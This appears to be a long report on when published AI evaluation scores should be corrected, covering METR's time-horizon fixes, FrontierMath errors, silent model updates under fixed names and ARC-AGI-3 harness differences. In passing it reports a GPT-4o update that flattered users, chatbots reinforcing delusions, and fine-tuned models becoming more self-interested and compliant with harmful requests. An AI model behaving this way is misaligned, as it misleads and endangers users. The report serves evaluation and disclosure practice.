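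METR described the first of these changes as progress being 20% more rapid. More exactly, the doubling time is about 20% shorter, which means 2.8 doublings a year instead of 2.2. METR attributed the change to the new tasks probably having a slightly different spread of difficulty, so that the two versions measure slightly different things. According to the LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year*, the most relevant news in the update for AI-watchers was that METR's estimates of progress had become a lot faster. The estimates did become faster, but the models were the same as before, and a reader could easily mistake the change in the test for faster AI progress.

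METR's page of current estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, labels the version 1.1 series as current and still offers the version 1.0 series with its date. But after the last logged update, in May 2026, an FAQ answer on the page still gave the old estimate of GPT-5's horizon, about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Anthropic similarly missed a caption when it corrected its Impossible Tasks scores.

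### A mistake in the curve

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected an error in its own analysis. It models the chance that an AI system succeeds at a task as

1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

where t is the length of the task, h is the system's 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR meant to choose the values of h and β that fit the results best. As METR explained later in March, its code had also been subtracting a penalty proportional to the square of β. Statisticians call this regularization and often use it deliberately, but here it had no good justification, and it made every curve flatter than the results warranted.

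A flatter curve moves the 50% point towards longer tasks for strong models and towards shorter tasks for weak ones. The strongest models pass most of the tasks in the suite, so their results determine the upper part of the curve, and the 50% point has to be extrapolated. Suppose a model succeeds at 80% of two-hour tasks. The curve crosses 50% at 8 hours if β is 1, and at 9.3 hours, or 17% longer, if β is 0.9. Weak models fail most of the suite, so their results determine the lower part of the curve, and flattening it moves the 50% point towards shorter tasks. The mistake therefore made recent models look better and the weakest ones worse, which would have exaggerated the pace of progress somewhat.

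The fix cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier models. METR could recalculate everything from saved results, whereas in January some of the models it wanted to re-test no longer existed.

A correction of up to 20% is small compared with the uncertainty. After the fix, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of just under 12 hours, and *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the interval as 5 to 66 hours. METR was still right to make the correction, since it knew the direction of the error and could remove it. Its log entry could have given the size of the error but mentions only "a regularization mistake that affected our measurements", so readers had to find the separate explanation.

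METR also looked at changes that would have had a larger effect than the correction. It tried eleven other ways to fit the curve, and reasonable alternatives lowered recent models' 50% horizons by as much as 35%. One of these, which used the same steepness for all models, better predicted results on tasks left out of the fit. Excluding the publicly available tasks would have cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a few optimisation tasks that the model did very well on. METR presented these results as a guide to the uncertainty and did not change its main estimates.

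This distinction seems sensible. The penalty was a mistake by METR's own standards, whereas competent statisticians disagree about which curve to use. If a developer could overwrite old scores whenever it preferred another method, it could keep switching methods until it liked the results. When a developer adopts a better method, it should publish the new estimate next to the old one.

Outsiders have produced such re-estimates. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rises across tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes. GPT-4's 57% drop, from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, lies within this range, so it may reflect only a small difference in how many tasks the model passed.

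ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, examined uncertainty in the human completion times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis, but including failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. This supports METR's view that the trend is more robust than any one model's score. The trend can still change, though, as the January change of tasks shortened the doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth.

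If a score depends on a fitted curve, repairing the test can lower the score even when the model passes more tasks. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on easy tasks had kept the fitted curve shallow, and without them it dropped more steeply. Fixing a broken easy task that a strong model had been failing could lower that model's headline score in the same way.

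### The November 2026 tasks

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called even the larger suite nearly saturated, meaning that the best models were passing almost all of its tasks. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its page in May, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. METR couldn't have measured horizons that long reliably in May. The doubling time is now about 110 days, but comparing it with the 131 days or the 89 days from January doesn't show whether progress has sped up or slowed down, because the tasks changed along with the models.

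The update also included tasks for which success is harder to define. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the designs useful. This result is a new measurement with no corresponding older score. It gives readers a reason to interpret the old horizons more narrowly, but it does not make any of them wrong.

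### FrontierMath

METR repaired its own test and ran the models itself. Old scores are harder to deal with when one organisation maintains the test and others have published the results, as happened with FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI.

On 11 May 2026 Epoch AI posted a notice on its benchmark page, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. An AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and Epoch believed most of the flags were valid. Earlier estimates had put the error rate at 7–10%, according to Value the Markets' *Epoch AI Revises FrontierMath Benchmark After Identifying Errors*. Epoch promised new scores after human review. It didn't yet know the right scores, so a warning was the most useful thing it could publish, and it gave readers a month's notice.

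Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12 on 12 June, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Together, these were 42% of the original 350, more than the first estimate. The changelog gives the numbers for each part of the benchmark and links to version 1, so readers can still look up what the old scores measured.

Scores rose after the repair, while the rankings stayed similar. Suppose, for example, that none of the 147 faulty problems could be answered correctly. A perfect model would then have scored 58% on version 1. A model that could solve 80% of the sound problems would have scored about 46%, and one that could solve 60% would have scored about 35%. Fixing the faulty problems would raise those scores to 80% and 60%, widening the gap from about 12 points to 20 without changing the order. Version 1 would have been fine for a customer who only wanted to know which model was better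 at mathematics, but it would have badly misled anyone who used the scores to judge how close AI was to research-level mathematics.

The repaired scores still need wide error bars, especially for Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark. Tier 4 now has 43 problems, and Epoch normally scores models on the 41 it keeps private. Each problem is worth 2.4 percentage points, and a model that solves half of them has a standard error of about 7.8 points. Two models ten points apart could easily rank in the opposite order on another set of equally difficult problems.

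Epoch's repair did not change the scores developers had already published. Any FrontierMath score in a model card from before 12 June 2026 is a version 1 score, whether or not the card identifies the version, and a later card may give a version 2 score under the same name. Most developers can't rerun the test themselves because the problems are private, so they would have to rely on Epoch. OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has exclusive access to part of it.

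A developer in this position may have accurately reported the model's score on the test as it then was, so it shouldn't overwrite the score if the card is to remain a record of the launch. But the score now needs an explanation, because the developer knows that more than two-fifths of the problems needed correcting or removing. The best solution is a short note identifying the score as a version 1 result and linking to Epoch's current results. If the card uses the score to support a claim about the model's capabilities, the note should also appear next to that claim.

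### Choosing what to do with the old number

The right treatment depends mainly on what the developer knows and whether it can work out the right score from results it has saved.

| What the developer knows | What to do with the old score |
|---|---|
| The score was wrong, and saved results give the right one | Overwrite it and give the old value in a note |
| The score may be wrong, but the right one isn't known yet | Leave it in place with a dated warning |
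| A mistake changed what the model saw or could do during the test | Re-run the affected questions, then overwrite |
| The score was right, but the test has since changed | Leave it, label the test version and report any new score separately |
| The test is too easy or too faulty to be informative | Retire the score from current comparisons and keep it in an archive |

A developer should correct every known error, however small. The size of the error should determine only how prominently the developer announces the correction. A change of 0.2 points needs only a line in the changelog, while one that reverses a safety ranking belongs at the top of the document and perhaps in a message to customers. If developers could leave small errors in place, one that fixed those that had lowered its scores and dismissed the rest as noise would gradually inflate its results, even though each correction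 was accurate. The same thing can happen without bad intent, because people look harder for mistakes when a score disappoints them. A developer can reduce the problem by checking its good results just as carefully, along with its rivals' scores if it ran those tests itself.

Re-runs need more care because each one adds random variation. The developer should fix the settings and the number of runs in advance, and publish the result whether the score rises or falls. It should also re-run as few questions as possible. In the 300-question example, re-running the whole test would change the score by about 1.8 points (one standard deviation) by chance. If the mistake affected only 20 typical questions, re-running those and keeping the other 280 results would reduce this to about 0.5 points, making the effect of the correction much easier to see.

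Re-running a test works only if the original model snapshot still exists. METR ran o1-preview and one version of GPT-4 on its new tasks, using the old software, before OpenAI withdrew them. A developer controls its own withdrawal dates, so it can do this more easily than an outsider can, and it has good reason to finish any pending re-tests before withdrawing a model. If the snapshot is gone, the old score should keep its warning permanently, because testing a newer snapshot with the same name would produce a result for a different model.

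Developers should keep retired scores available. When a test becomes too easy, the old results are still accurate, and they may be the only ones available for models that nobody can run any more. METR's three oldest points are useful for this reason. Old records are also useful when a test had serious faults. Epoch's link to version 1 lets anyone who finds an old FrontierMath score in a card check which problems it came from and how many of them Epoch later fixed.

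## Does a new or changed model make earlier results out of date?

The FrontierMath scores in older model cards went out of date because Epoch AI repaired the test. A score can also go out of date when the model changes and the test stays the same. This misleads readers mostly when the changed model keeps its old name.

When a developer releases a new model under a new name, the old results stay true of the old model. Anthropic didn't have to revise the Opus 4 card when Opus 4.1 came out, and customers who stayed on Opus 4 could keep relying on it. A link from the old card to the new one is useful, but readers who miss it still get accurate information about the old model.

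Problems can arise when a system changes but keeps its name. A developer may point an alias at a new snapshot, so customers who request the model by name get one that the published results don't describe. A developer may also update the model, or the software that serves it, without announcing the change. In both cases, readers may apply the old results to a system that nobody has tested, and after an unannounced update they don't know that they should check.

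### New snapshots behind old names

The Chinese developer DeepSeek has offered a model under the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) counted ten documented releases under that name over nineteen months. DeepSeek listed them in its public release notes, but an undated test result for "deepseek-chat" could come from any of these versions. Even when a result is dated, readers have to look up which version was tested.

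You can't tell from a model's name whether it is an alias. According to Anthropic's documentation, "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that model, while "claude-sonnet-4-6" is a permanent identifier for one snapshot. Anthropic changed its naming system with the 4.6 generation, and it says that people commonly mistake such undated names for ones that always point to the newest version.

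In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou published the first widely read evidence of how much successive versions of a model can differ. They compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and found that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. An earlier draft of their paper had used only prime numbers and reported a fall from 97.6% to 2.4%. Critics pointed out that a model would produce this result if it had switched from usually answering "prime" to usually answering "composite", without losing any mathematical ability. The change wasn't secret, because OpenAI offered the two versions under separate dated names, but customers who used the alias "gpt-4" were moved from one version to the other automatically.

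In April 2025, OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT, and the model began flattering users and endorsing bad ideas. OpenAI started withdrawing the update within days. It later said that its usual tests and user trials had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company had no pre-release test specifically for sycophancy (excessive agreement with users), so repeating every test in the GPT-4o card would probably not have caught the problem.

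*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) found that test results for the model alias "gpt-5-chat-latest" reversed between August and early October 2025. Each test was a 20-turn conversation between a chatbot and a simulated user with delusional or conspiratorial beliefs, started from one of 14 opening prompts. An earlier run of the same prompts, in August, recorded about ten times as much bad behaviour, such as reinforcing delusions, as good behaviour, such as pushing back. By early October, good behaviour outweighed bad by a similar factor. GPT-4o's results barely changed over the same period, so a difference in procedure probably didn't cause the reversal.

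OpenAI's addendum on GPT-5 Instant covers an update from the same period, so Kirgis and colleagues may well have measured that update's effect. Even so, a researcher who cited the August result in November using the model's alias would have been describing the wrong model. The developer can prevent this by publishing a dated list of the snapshots behind each alias.

### Changes under a fixed name

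A fixed snapshot should solve the problem, and it mostly seems to for the largest developers. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses where companies serve models to other software. Every hour they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities that the model gave to its possible first word fragments. These probabilities fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, so they compared the average of 24 readings with the average of the next 24 and flagged a change only if the gap was far outside the endpoint's normal range.

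Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. None was on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, and 34 affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and many companies host. The method can't identify the cause of a change or its effect on test scores. In one case, the company had probably just changed how its software displayed word fragments. When Chauvin and colleagues asked four companies about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details. Nebius AI, one of the two that declined, said it makes changes regularly.

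A second monitoring study by the same group, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), used a method that needs only the model's answers and found lasting changes on 8 of 53 endpoints in 23 days. The changelog of the hosting company Together AI confirms one of them. On 29 January, Together AI redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different, 14-billion-parameter model. Mistral's published results for the smaller model were still correct, but they no longer applied to the model those customers were getting. Developers of open-weight models can't keep track of every host, so hosts should disclose such changes.

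There is also some evidence of changes to snapshots served by the large developers. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compares answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 in June and August 2026, under the same identifier, which Anthropic documents as permanent. The measured effect of option order on the model's answers roughly halved, from −0.176 to −0.091, while the effect of the verb in the question was −0.273 both times. With reasoning effort set to low, the model reasoned before answering in 59% of the June trials but in none of the August trials.

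Anthropic may still have kept its promise, which covers a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) and its configuration. Anthropic says in its documentation that the surrounding software, such as safety classifiers and the system that routes requests, may change, and that the effects are minor. The evidence for the halving is limited because it comes from 11 matched groups of questions, but two larger comparisons found declines of 41% to 48%. The cause of the decline is unknown.

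A similar finding about an OpenAI model is harder to interpret. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used the snapshot "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" to judge the work of AI agents that adapt to feedback. An effect of its judgments on the agents' preferences averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The paper calls a silent update the only plausible explanation, but a software fault in the experiment could also produce eight exact zeros. Chauvin and colleagues tracked the same snapshot from June to December 2025 and detected no change, but it could have changed later.

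Companies can also change a service by accident. In September 2025, Anthropic published an account of three faults that had made Claude's answers worse in August and early September. One fault sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs, affecting 16% of the model's requests in the worst hour. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Anthropic acknowledged that its evaluations had missed the decline users were reporting. The scores in its model cards were still correct for the models when served properly, so an incident notice with dates and affected models was more useful than new scores would have been.

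### What an outsider can verify

Monitoring can show that something changed, but to know whether a published result still applies, a reader must also know which version the developer tested. Abraham and Bucknall examined whether readers can find this out from public information. They scored nine developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) on 29 questions about version names, changelogs, retirement policies and safety reports. They also scored seven hosting companies. One person assigned the scores and linked each to a source, and a co-author audited the evidence. Nobody repeated the scoring independently, so another rater might have scored a few borderline cases differently.

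| What the developer provides | Number of developers |
|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| A public changelog or release notes | 8 of 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Documentation of names that stay fixed to one snapshot | 5 of 9 |
| A central list of the snapshots behind its aliases | 2 of 9 |
| A safety report that names the exact snapshot tested | 1 of 9 |
| The snapshot currently behind its chatbot | 0 of 7 |
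| A way for outsiders to confirm that the served model is the tested one | 0 of 9 |

Changelogs record launches and price changes more reliably than changes in behaviour. Most developers don't describe behaviour changes to existing models. The exact number that do is unclear, because Abraham and Bucknall give it as four in words but as three in the score beside it.

OpenAI's card for GPT-5 is detailed but leaves out the key fact of which snapshot produced which result. It reports safety results for "gpt-5-main" and "gpt-5-thinking", but developers who build on the model request snapshots such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". Anthropic was the only developer that named a tested snapshot. Its card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that it ran its evaluations on the final released version, but some dangerous-capability figures come from other internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards.

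The last row shows zero because its standard is very demanding. A model's response to another program usually includes the model's name, but the developer supplies that name and outsiders can't check it. They also can't see whether the developer has changed the safety classifier or the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. The hosting company Replicate comes closest to a solution by labelling each version with a code calculated from its contents, so any change produces a new code. Customers still have to trust Replicate to run the version the code identifies.

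The study measured what companies disclose, so it can't show how often they update models silently. Its most useful finding for model cards is that only one developer names the tested snapshot. Adding the snapshot's identifier takes one line and would prevent most confusion over aliases. Proving that the developer is serving that snapshot would be much harder, and mainly matters to readers who think the developer might be wrong or dishonest about what it is running.

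### Results from models that nobody could use

Sometimes the results published at launch come from an earlier version of the model than the one released. OpenAI's December 2024 card for o1, its first full reasoning model, combined results from two versions. OpenAI ran some safety tests on the version it released, but it ran its dangerous-capability tests on a "near-final" version, which outside testers also used. It said the later changes had improved how well the model followed instructions and formats, and judged that the earlier results still applied.

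Meta's launch of Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 was more misleading. Meta advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. That score would have put the model in second place, but it came from an experimental version tuned for conversation, which Meta mentioned in the launch material but didn't release. The version that people could download ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it.

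Both companies' measurements may have been correct. The 1417 was a real score for the experimental model, but Meta made the mistake of using it to promote another one. Meta should have moved that score to a separate, clearly labelled row and put the released model's score in the main table. OpenAI's card already identified the version used in each set of tests, so readers could at least see which results depended on the company's judgment that the versions were similar enough.

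Testing an unreleased version of a model can be reasonable for dangerous capabilities. If a version without safeguards can't help someone build a weapon, the released version probably can't either. Using an unreleased version for a coding score would be unacceptable, because customers would be choosing a product based on the performance of a model they can't buy.

### Changes that should trigger disclosure or new tests

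Abraham and Bucknall argue that rules based on terms such as "material change" leave too much to the developer's discretion. They propose three triggers, each with its own duty.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large enough shift on a set of benchmarks, a significant change in what the model refuses on a fixed set of safety prompts, or a new dangerous capability | Repeat the full evaluation |
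| Drift | A large enough change in behaviour across many prompts, under an unchanged name | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to the system prompt, safety classifier, tools, routing, reasoning budget or similar parts | Log and disclose the change within a fixed period |

The component trigger is the easiest to apply, because it requires no measurement and a developer normally knows when it has edited a system prompt. It can still miss unauthorised changes. Chauvin and colleagues list three incidents from 2025 in which altered system prompts reached users of xAI's Grok on the social network X. The company blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. A complete log would at least have helped others identify which answers came from the altered versions.

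The capability trigger might not have gone off for the GPT-4o update of April 2025, because OpenAI's pre-release tests looked good and didn't cover sycophancy. A drift trigger would have been more likely to go off, since it responds to any change in behaviour across a wide range of prompts, including changes that nobody thought to test for.

To use a drift trigger, a developer needs a way to measure drift. *RADE* (2026), a proposed framework for operating language models safely, suggests

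D = Pr(g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x))

where g is the type of outcome that each version produces for a request x, such as answering or refusing, and D is the share of requests for which the type changes. Suppose a model refuses 100 of 1,000 prompts before and after an update, but 50 of the refusals are for different prompts. The refusal rate is 10% both times, so a table of averages would show no change. D is also 10%, because 50 prompts went from refusal to answer and 50 went the other way. The developer would then inspect those 100 prompts, some of which may have changed for the better. D misses any change within an answer, so *RADE* recommends scoring correctness as well.

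Two runs of the same model version usually differ on some answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that Chen, Zaharia and Zou found such differences 2.8% of the time in one comparison and 7.0% in another. A developer should therefore run the old version twice and compare the difference between those runs with the difference between the old and new versions. It should also report different kinds of behaviour separately. In a preliminary run of Kaplan's tests, the overall score across seven kinds of behaviour didn't change, although two of them had clearly shifted.

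Changes in individual answers can matter even when a model improves on average. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, uses the term "update opacity" for users' inability to understand how or why an update changed a system. In one example, a doctor enters the same symptoms and history for two patients, one before an update and one after, and gets different diagnoses. Hatherley also cites evidence that updates can disrupt users' sense of when to trust a system, which temporarily lowers the accuracy of the person and system together. A changelog entry that gives only the new average score doesn't show these users how individual answers changed.

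The main risk with triggers is that developers will optimise for them. If the prompts are fixed and publicly known, a developer can keep the model's answers to them stable while its behaviour changes elsewhere. Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the tests or giving qualified outsiders a secret set, but acknowledge that neither would remove the problem. With rotating tests, the developer would have to run both the old and new versions of the model on each new set to keep the scores comparable. *RADE* recommends a permanent set for continuity along with a fresh one.

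Outsiders may also need legal permission to run such checks. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers' terms either ban benchmarking or restrict competitive use in ways that could discourage it. Most of the six only restrict competitive use, which may never affect an academic researcher. The study recommends legal protection for testing in the public interest. Such protection seems necessary if regulators want to rely on anyone other than the developers to detect drift.

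### Retesting only what an update affects

Repeating every test after every update would be expensive, and much of the work would confirm what the developer already knew. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that an update reopens only the claims whose object, conditions or assumptions it changes. In Reynolds's account, a benchmark score supports a claim about real use only through a series of steps. These might go from the test questions to similar questions, then to a customer's own tasks, then to the results after a person has checked the work. Each step needs its own evidence, and an update may undermine the evidence for some steps but not others.

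Reynolds gives an invented example of an Ontario law firm whose AI assistant searches a legal database and drafts short memos, which lawyers check line by line. The firm tests it on 200 questions about whether a termination clause is enforceable. Of the drafts, 38 have a substantive defect, such as a missing court decision, but only one memo still has a defect after review. The upper 95% confidence limit for the defect rate after review is 2.35%, below the firm's tolerance of 3%, which supports using the assistant on these questions. On 200 questions about notice periods, 18 memos still have defects after review, so the assistant fails.

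Applying the argument to four possible updates shows how much work it could save.

| Update | What still holds | What needs testing |
|---|---|---|
| The firm adds a third type of question | All existing results | The new type only |
| The firm rewrites its review instructions | The benchmark score and the defect rates in drafts | Memos after review |
| The database adds new court decisions | The benchmark score | Drafts and reviewed memos, after the firm updates its lists of required decisions |
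| The developer replaces the model | The questions, reference lists and scoring rules | The benchmark score, drafts and reviewed memos |

The argument saves a lot of testing for the first two updates. When the developer replaces the model, the firm has to measure all the results again, so the argument mostly saves preparation. That is still valuable, since two lawyers had to compile the list of required decisions for every question.

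Reynolds explains why the firm should not skip the review stage, even though its lawyers had already reduced 38 defective drafts to one defective memo. Lawyers easily spot an invented citation, but they may not notice that a fluent memo omits an important decision. If the new model invents fewer citations but omits more important decisions, it could produce better drafts and worse final memos.

The firm could use a smaller sample for the retest than the original 200 questions. To bring the upper limit below 3% again, it would need 99 termination-clause questions with no defects after review, or 157 with one defect. As with any re-run, it should choose the number in advance. It also needs new questions if it used the old ones to adjust the assistant.

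The same reasoning applies to a developer's model card. If a developer changes only a safety classifier, it should re-run the tests of harmful requests and jailbreaks and check whether the classifier now blocks harmless requests. It can keep most of the coding scores. If it retrains the model, almost every result in the card may no longer hold, because almost all of them describe the model's output.

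Kaplan's experiments are evidence against assuming that a model's other results still stand after a developer retrains it for a narrow purpose, such as better medical answers. Kaplan trained two small open-weight models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and then tested them on unrelated matters. Harmful advice made the models more self-interested and more willing to comply with harmful requests, and it had a far larger effect than correct advice. One of the models seemed unaffected with reasoning turned on, even when three-quarters of its training advice was harmful, but with reasoning turned off it got steadily worse as the harmful share increased.

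Kaplan trained small models on deliberately harmful data, so ordinary updates to large models will probably have weaker side effects. But Kaplan cites earlier work in which training on entirely harmless data weakened a model's safety behaviour. A developer can't tell from the purpose of an update which behaviours it will affect. After retraining, the developer should at least run a sample of tests from every group in the model card, with reasoning both on and off, and repeat any group in full if its sample shows an unexpected change.

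Full retesting is still necessary when nobody can say what changed, because the developer then can't tell which results are safe to keep. Reynolds also says the amount of retesting should depend on the stakes and on how broad a claim the results have to support. A developer that uses a test to conclude that its model can't help make a biological weapon should repeat the whole test after any retraining, since repeating only part of it might miss a rare but catastrophic success.

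Small updates can also add up. If a developer retests only when a score falls by more than two points from one version to the next, five successive drops of one point will not trigger a retest, although the model is now five points worse. Comparing each version with the last one that was fully tested would trigger a retest at the third update.

OpenAI's decision about o1 illustrates this case for partial retesting. Even a seemingly narrow change like better instruction-following could help a model complete a long hacking exercise, so it was relevant to the dangerous-capability tests that OpenAI had run on the near-final version. OpenAI could have checked with little effort whether the old results still applied by re-running a sample of those tests on the released version.

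## Do changes in test or deployment settings call for revised numbers?

A score can change a great deal without any change to the model. For example, a tester may let the model retain more information or run it on a larger machine, or a developer may put a different safety filter in front of it. The old score is still accurate for the old settings, so it rarely needs correcting. But readers may need a second score beside it, and sometimes the developer should reconsider a safety conclusion based on the old one.

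### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple turn-based games whose rules and goals players must discover by experimenting. A model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the nonprofit that runs the test published two results. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness at maximum reasoning effort, at a cost of $26,098, and 99.9% with an adapter for OpenAI's models at high effort, at a cost of $18,817.

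The harnesses differ in what information the model retains. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and it replaces older material with a summary when the conversation gets long (compaction).

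OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, performed without those settings. The official harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time from its past moves and brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

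ARC Prize tested Astra at six effort levels with each harness:

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, OpenAI adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, OpenAI adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
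| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

The two headline scores differ in effort as well as harness, so comparing them doesn't isolate the adapter's effect. The adapter added 36 points at maximum effort, 45 at high and 80 at low. Effort changed the score a lot with the standard harness but hardly at all with the adapter. With both harnesses, the run at maximum effort cost the least, perhaps because a model that plans well wastes fewer moves.

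ARC Prize runs each test only once, so differences of a point or two in the adapter column may be noise. OpenAI still seems to have picked the best score. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the draft launch post sent to journalists gave 98.6%, which matches the maximum-effort run, and that the live post gave 99.99%. The gap is trivial in this case.

### The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol

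Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the standard harness, so the reports credited Astra with gains that came from the adapter. With the standard harness, Astra scores 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement, but 55 points rather than 92. TNW acknowledged that its launch coverage had made the same mistake.

Sol has no listed score for the comparison that would match Astra's 99.9%:

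| Model | Games | Standard harness | With retained reasoning and compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Semi-private | 7.8% | None listed |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | 62.7% | 99.9% |

ARC Prize uses the semi-private games for its official scores and keeps them off the web. OpenAI ran Sol on the public games, where the two settings almost tripled its score and cut its output to a sixth. Tripling 7.8% is not a reliable way to fill the gap in the table, because the two sets of games differ. ARC Prize describes the public games as harder, yet Sol did better on them.

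OpenAI's experiment led to another uneven comparison. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, which was the official score from the standard setup. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) explains that the foundation tested that model only at high effort because the testing window was short, whereas OpenAI ran Sol at maximum effort. Because the two scores come from different games, harnesses and effort levels, comparing them can't establish which model is better.

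ARC Prize promised in September to publish both kinds of result and label each one. But on 22 November, its *Results* page had a single ARC-AGI-3 column with no harness labels. It listed GPT-6 at 99.95%, above Opus 5 at 30.16% and GPT-5.6 at 7.78%, so readers would naturally make the same comparison that had misled people at launch. The foundation hadn't listed adapter runs for either older model. Until it does, the page needs a second column with those models' entries left blank.

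Newer models have scores both with an adapter and with the standard harness, and a different model leads in each setting. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports figures that the foundation released on 4 December. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with an adapter and 70.3% with the standard harness, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 led with the standard harness, at 81.2%. The results page lists it at 97.72%, presumably from an adapter run, which puts it behind GPT-6.2 Astra.

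### The case for each harness

OpenAI justifies the adapter by arguing that customers already have these features. It trains its models to keep their reasoning and uses both settings in ChatGPT and Codex, so a test without the settings measures a setup that few users of those products will encounter. Outside developers can turn the settings on too, but those whose software discards the reasoning between steps may get results closer to the standard score, which is a reason to keep publishing that score.

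ARC Prize argues that the standard harness allows comparison between companies. A custom harness can also contain much of the solution. The Decoder described tests with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-built harness and 0% on an unfamiliar game. Most of the skill in the first result evidently came from the people who built the harness.

That objection doesn't apply to OpenAI's adapter. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, rules out harnesses built for the benchmark but accepts general settings available to every customer. He acknowledges that using different settings for each company may be unfair, but The Decoder reports that he considers this acceptable if testers clearly state the settings and the cost.

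The better main figure depends on the claim it has to support. A customer choosing a product should look at the adapter score, while someone tracking progress from Sol to Astra needs the standard one. Comparisons with human performance also need a label identifying the test setup. OpenAI's launch post quotes ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, as saying Astra had beaten the human baseline for efficiency on 96% of levels, "effectively reaching human parity". This result came from the adapter, but the quotation omits that detail.

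When a test gets a new harness, a developer should add the new score to its table as a separate row and keep the old score unchanged. It should also re-test the older models it compares against, or leave their cells blank. Re-testing can be expensive. ARC Prize's policy caps a run at $10,000, and every Astra run cost more than that. OpenAI can't produce Sol's missing score itself because ARC Prize doesn't give companies the semi-private games.

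### Larger machines and other test conditions

Some published tables name the harness, but few describe the computers used, which can affect scores on tests in which a model writes and runs programs. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard, and that server faults were causing up to 6% of tasks to fail. Anthropic's servers shut down a task the moment it exceeded the recommended memory, while the leaderboard's servers let tasks exceed it briefly.

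Anthropic then ran one Claude model with the same harness and tasks at six resource levels, from the recommended amount, strictly enforced, to no limit at all. It gave detailed figures for three of them:

| Resource limit | Tasks lost to server faults | Score compared with strict limit |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
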